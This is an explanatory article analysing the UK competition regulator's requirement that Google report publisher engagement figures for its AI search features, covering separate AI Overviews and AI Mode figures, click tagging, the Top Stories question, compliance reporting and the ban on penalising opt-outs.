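Since 3 December 2026, UK law has required Google to give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in its AI search features. The AI reports now contain most of what the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects. The weakest points are identifying AI clicks, which takes some work, and the uncertainty over Top Stories.

### How the duty arose

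Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can designate a company as having strategic market status if the company has strong, lasting market power and is strategically important in a particular digital activity. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules for that company alone. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. When it announced the publisher requirement, the CMA noted that the designation doesn't imply that Google has acted anti-competitively.

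On 28 January 2026, the CMA began consulting on Google's use of publishers' content in AI. It was concerned that publishers had too little choice over that use, too little information about it and too little credit in AI answers. On 3 June, the day Google announced the AI reports, the CMA imposed the publisher requirement, its first conduct requirement for Google.

The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the binding text. Most of it came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after the notice. The duty to let publishers opt out individual pages takes effect on 3 March 2027, because Google told the CMA it needed nine months to build that control. The requirement lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA varies or revokes it first.

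The CMA defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, so a carpet-cleaning firm has the same rights as a newspaper. The duties depend on where the reader is, so a newspaper in Toronto is entitled to figures on AI answers that Google shows to people in Manchester, but not on those it shows to people in Toronto.

### What Google has to report

The rule on figures is a single sentence, paragraph 7, which requires Google to provide "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with publishers' content where its AI search features use it. Impressions and clicks are mentioned only in the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which explain how the regulator reads each paragraph.

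Under note 7, the figures should enable publishers to make an informed decision about opting out. Note 8 lists the data the CMA expects:

- impressions, including data on where an AI feature attributes content to the publisher
- clicks, with a means of easily identifying them so that publishers can assess their quality
- click-through rate.

Under note 9, Google should provide these figures separately for each publisher, keep them apart from figures for ordinary results and other non-AI search features, and provide them through a commonly accessible platform such as Search Console.

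Google has to report how far it has followed the notes, but it can depart from them if it can show the CMA that its approach still complies with paragraph 7. A missing item is therefore not automatically a breach. If Google had left out click-through rates, for example, it could have argued that publishers can calculate the rates themselves by dividing clicks by impressions. Reports without clicks would have been much harder to defend, because a publisher can't make an informed decision about opting out without knowing how many clicks are at stake.

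### Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode

The most common request about data in the consultation was for separate figures for each AI feature. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains its decision, names 16 respondents who asked for this, including the BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and Skyscanner. Some argued that people use AI Overviews and AI Mode differently and that the two send different amounts of traffic to websites. Separate figures would let publishers adapt their content and commercial plans to each feature.

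Google replied that the two features increasingly work as one. People can move from an overview into AI Mode without losing the context of their search, so Google argued that counting the clicks separately would misrepresent how people searched. It also said that combined figures would be more useful than separate ones, which would be highly volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA removed Google's explanation of the volatility from the published decision, so outsiders can't assess it.

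Google's point about people moving between features has some merit. Someone might read about wine stains in an AI Overview, ask a follow-up question in AI Mode and click a link there. The overview contributed to that click, but separate figures would count it only under AI Mode. However, Google already treats a follow-up question as a new search with new impressions. It also published separate user numbers for AI Overviews and AI Mode in June, so it can evidently tell the two apart for some purposes.

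The volatility argument works better for impressions than for click-through rates. Suppose Google starts answering more questions about carpets in AI Mode and fewer in AI Overviews:

| | June impressions | June clicks | June rate | July impressions | July clicks | July rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| AI Mode | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
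| **Both** | **10,000** | **170** | **1.7%** | **10,000** | **125** | **1.25%** |

The combined impressions stay at 10,000, while the separate counts change a great deal, as Google would predict. But the combined click-through rate falls by about a quarter, even though the rate within each feature is unchanged. The carpet-cleaning firm would see only the bottom row and might start rewriting pages that have nothing wrong with them.

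Google could also publish both versions. Its Search report already has a total and a breakdown by device, and site owners who find the breakdown too erratic can ignore it. The main drawback would be that separate figures for small sites might be too low to be useful.

The CMA's position is easier to defend legally than practically. The opt-out control covers both features at once, so one combined figure shows how many clicks the choice could affect. The CMA also decided not to require a separate control for each feature. It accepted that separate controls could be effective, but thought they might be more of a burden for Google and too complicated for publishers.

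Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode would still help site owners decide whether to opt out. Suppose two sites each get 2,000 clicks a month from Google's AI features. One gets 1,800 of them from AI Overviews, where many readers could click an ordinary link further down instead. The other gets 1,800 from AI Mode, which has no list of ordinary results beside the answer. Both owners see the same total, but the second site would probably lose far more readers by opting out.

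The CMA also expects the figures to help publishers understand what drives traffic to their sites and improve their content. The combined data are less useful for this, as the July example shows. In one short paragraph, the CMA concluded that it had not "at this stage" seen a convincing case for more detailed data, without saying whether it accepted Google's claim about volatility. It must keep the requirement under review, so it could return to the question.

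Respondents also asked how often Google crawls their content and for what purpose, what kinds of searches lead to AI answers that use it, and how AI features affect traffic compared with traditional search. The CMA didn't require Google to provide any of this. Google's query groups should partly answer the question about searches, although the notes don't require them. Without figures on how AI features affect traffic, the AI reports can't address publishers' main complaint.

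### Who should measure the quality of a click

Some publishers also asked Google for indicators of the quality of AI clicks, such as how deeply visitors engage with a site, how many buy something, and whether a click came from a person or a machine. Google argued that most publishers could already judge quality by combining Search Console with their own analytics. It also objected that new quality measures would force it to disclose its methods while its competitors kept theirs private.

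Google's first argument was weak at the time, because publishers couldn't yet reliably identify clicks from AI features in their analytics. The CMA found the existing information insufficient but agreed that Google shouldn't have to produce a new measure. It decided instead that Google should label visits from AI features so that publishers could assess them with their own analytics.

Its main reason was that publishers would trust their own assessments more than Google's. Publishers also value different things from Google. If someone opened the carpet-cleaning firm's page, noted the phone number and returned to Google within ten seconds, Reid probably wouldn't count that as a quality click, even if the person then rang to book. Unlike Google, the firm can ask callers how they found it.

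Even with labels, a firm's analytics usually can't show whether a visitor who left after ten seconds closed the browser or went back to the results and chose a competitor. Only Google can observe that. Labels also leave the analysis to the publisher. A national newspaper has staff who can compare thousands of visits, but a small firm may have a dozen AI clicks a month and nobody to analyse them.

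Outsiders also cannot use the labels to test Google's claim that clicks from Search have improved in quality overall, because each publisher sees only its own visitors. The CMA's choice helps a publisher decide what to do with its own site, which is the purpose of paragraph 7, but it is less useful in the public argument about Google's effect on the web.

### The reports compared with the notes

The CMA doesn't seem to have published any assessment of the December figures. Comparing the reports with notes 8 and 9 gives this provisional result:

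| What the CMA expects | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | Met | Both AI reports count the links that people see |
| Where Google attributes the content | Unclear | The reports list the linked pages, but not where in an answer the link appeared |
| Clicks | Met | Google began adding them to both reports on 1 December |
| An easy way to identify those clicks | Partly met | Google tags AI clicks in the UK, but people also share links that contain the tag |
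| Click-through rate | Met | Both reports include it |
| Separation from ordinary results | Unclear | The AI figures have their own reports, but may include clicks on Top Stories |
| Figures for each publisher | Partly met | Owners can see their own sites' data, but sites with too little data get no report |
| An accessible platform | Met | Search Console is free, and the CMA names it as an example |

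The word "where" makes the item on attribution unclear. If the CMA means the place within an answer, Google doesn't meet the requirement. If it means the occasions on which Google credits a publisher, the impression count is enough. The second meaning is more likely because the CMA refused to require more detailed data, but the notes leave both possible.

Google calculates click-through rate in the usual way, by dividing clicks by impressions, and the CMA probably means the same calculation. Its definition uses the words "clicks" and "impressions", but describes the rate as the percentage of users who click. Taken literally, that is a different measure, because one person can account for several impressions.

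Whether Google has provided an easy way to identify clicks depends on how much work counts as easy. A site owner can search for the tag in any analytics program, but also needs to check the referrer, as Search Engine Journal recommends. A newspaper's analyst can set this up in an afternoon, but the owner of a carpet-cleaning firm may never learn that the tag exists. Google could largely fix the problem with a clear guide, or with a label that analytics programs recognise automatically.

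The Top Stories question could matter more. Under note 9, Google should fully separate the AI figures from other search features. If Google includes clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview in the AI figures, it could argue that the whole overview is an AI feature. A publisher could reply that Top Stories existed long before AI Overviews and that moving the box into one doesn't make it an AI feature. Wilson-Beales calls this the biggest gap in the report.

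The notes also don't require Google to offer the figures through an API, keep them for longer than 16 months or produce an overall report without AI data. The lack of these features is inconvenient, but it is hard to call it a breach.

The requirement covers AI features "within general search", and the only examples in the definition are AI Overviews and AI Mode. It may also cover the AI features in Discover, depending on how the CMA defined general search in its 2025 designation. Google reports and tags clicks from Discover anyway.

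### Early reactions and the first compliance report

Publishers had little warning that the data would arrive in time. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 2 November, a month before the deadline, Google had nothing to announce about further AI data.

Publishers said little publicly in the first days after the release. Wilson-Beales, who advises them, welcomed the chance to check Google's claims but criticised the gaps in the data. He didn't discuss whether the reports comply with the law. The trade bodies that had asked for separate figures don't appear to have commented yet, perhaps only because their members are still studying the data.

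In its first compliance report, due by 3 January 2027, Google has to describe the figures it gives publishers, explain how it has complied and summarise the feedback it has received. It also has to report how far it followed the notes, so it would need to justify any departure from them in that report. The second report follows six months later. After the first year, Google reports annually if the CMA is generally satisfied.

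It is uncertain how much of this the public will see. On 3 June, the CMA announced that Google would have to publish its compliance reports. In the decision issued the same day, however, the CMA said only that it expects to require Google to publish a summary or a version without confidential information.

Several publishers asked for an independent audit at the start, because Google would otherwise be the main source of evidence about its own conduct. Google called an audit inefficient and disproportionate, and preferred to rely on its internal processes. The CMA decided against an initial audit, but it can commission an independent expert later, demand information from Google or open an investigation. It also plans to gather evidence from publishers. A publisher whose tagged visits far exceed its UK AI clicks, even after the referrer check, could send the CMA both sets of figures as evidence.

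### The ban on penalising opt-outs

Under paragraph 9, Google must not try to prevent publishers from opting out, or penalise them for it by ranking them lower or otherwise disadvantaging them in the rest of Search. Without this rule, the figures would be a poor guide to whether to opt out. A publisher might calculate that it would lose 800 clicks a month by opting out, then lose thousands more because Google had moved its ordinary links down the page.

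The ban covers presentation as well as ranking. According to the CMA, a site that opts out shouldn't lose features such as the extracts below its ordinary links. Google also must not change how it displays the site in order to reduce clicks.

Unlike the duty to provide figures, the ban isn't expressly limited to results that people see in the UK. The CMA added it after the consultation because publishers might fear that Google would retaliate in other countries. If a British newspaper opts out in the UK, Google must not respond by ranking it lower in the United States.

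The ban will be hard to enforce because it depends on Google's purpose. The CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect of an opt-out on rankings. Suppose the carpet-cleaning firm opts out and its wine-stain guide then falls from third place to fifth. Google might have penalised the firm for opting out, which would be illegal. Or the guide may have fallen because fewer people discovered it through AI answers, so fewer websites linked to it. The firm can't tell which happened from its own data. But if many sites that opted out fell similarly, and comparable sites that hadn't did not, the CMA would have a reason to investigate.

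A separate UK rule will require Google to rank organic results objectively, Saran (2026) reported on 18 June in *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*. That could give an excluded site another ground for complaint if its position fell without a good reason.

The ban protects a publisher only outside Google's AI features, so it may not cover the possible loss of Top Stories. If Google treats the Top Stories box inside an AI Overview as part of the overview, opting out includes being removed from the box. If the box is an ordinary search feature, removing a newspaper that has opted out looks like a disadvantage that paragraph 9 forbids. Google would struggle to justify treating the headlines as ordinary links in the click figures but as AI links when a publisher opts out.

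Tobitt reported in July that Google's new payment deals prevent publishers from opting out. The CMA doesn't regard such terms as a breach in themselves, because the notes allow Google to negotiate agreements about the use of the controls. Google can also promote the benefits of staying in. A publisher that turns down a deal to keep its freedom to opt out may lose money, but under the CMA's reading Google hasn't penalised it.

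### Other countries, and Google's reasons for going further

No other country appears to impose a similar duty to report AI clicks. The CMA used the phrase "world first" mainly for the opt-out, not the figures. The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition rules. The investigation could eventually lead to new obligations, but it doesn't itself require Google to report anything.

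Google nevertheless released its figures worldwide, and it presents them as a service to site owners. In June it said it wanted to give them insight and control as search habits changed, and in December it said the new data would help them adapt to the ways people search. On the lack of click data in the June reports, Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google as saying it was still working out which insights would be "most helpful".

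The timing suggests that UK law influenced when Google released the figures. Google announced the reports on the day the CMA imposed the requirement, tested them first on UK sites and added click data two days before the deadline. This evidence is circumstantial, but three coincidences seem unlikely. Site owners had been asking for such data since 2024.

Site owners in Canada and India also got the figures, which UK law doesn't require. The CMA had expected that Google might comply beyond the UK, since this could reduce the cost of running a separate system there. One version of Search Console for everyone may be easier to maintain. Google may also have hoped to discourage other regulators from writing their own rules, or have given in to pressure from site owners. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

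The day after the CMA's decision, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend the opt-out control to the rest of the world too. But Google adds the click tag only for people in the UK, where it has to offer some means of identifying AI clicks. A newspaper in Toronto would find the tag just as useful for its Canadian readers. So neither a general wish to help site owners nor a policy of doing only what the law demands can fully explain what Google has released.
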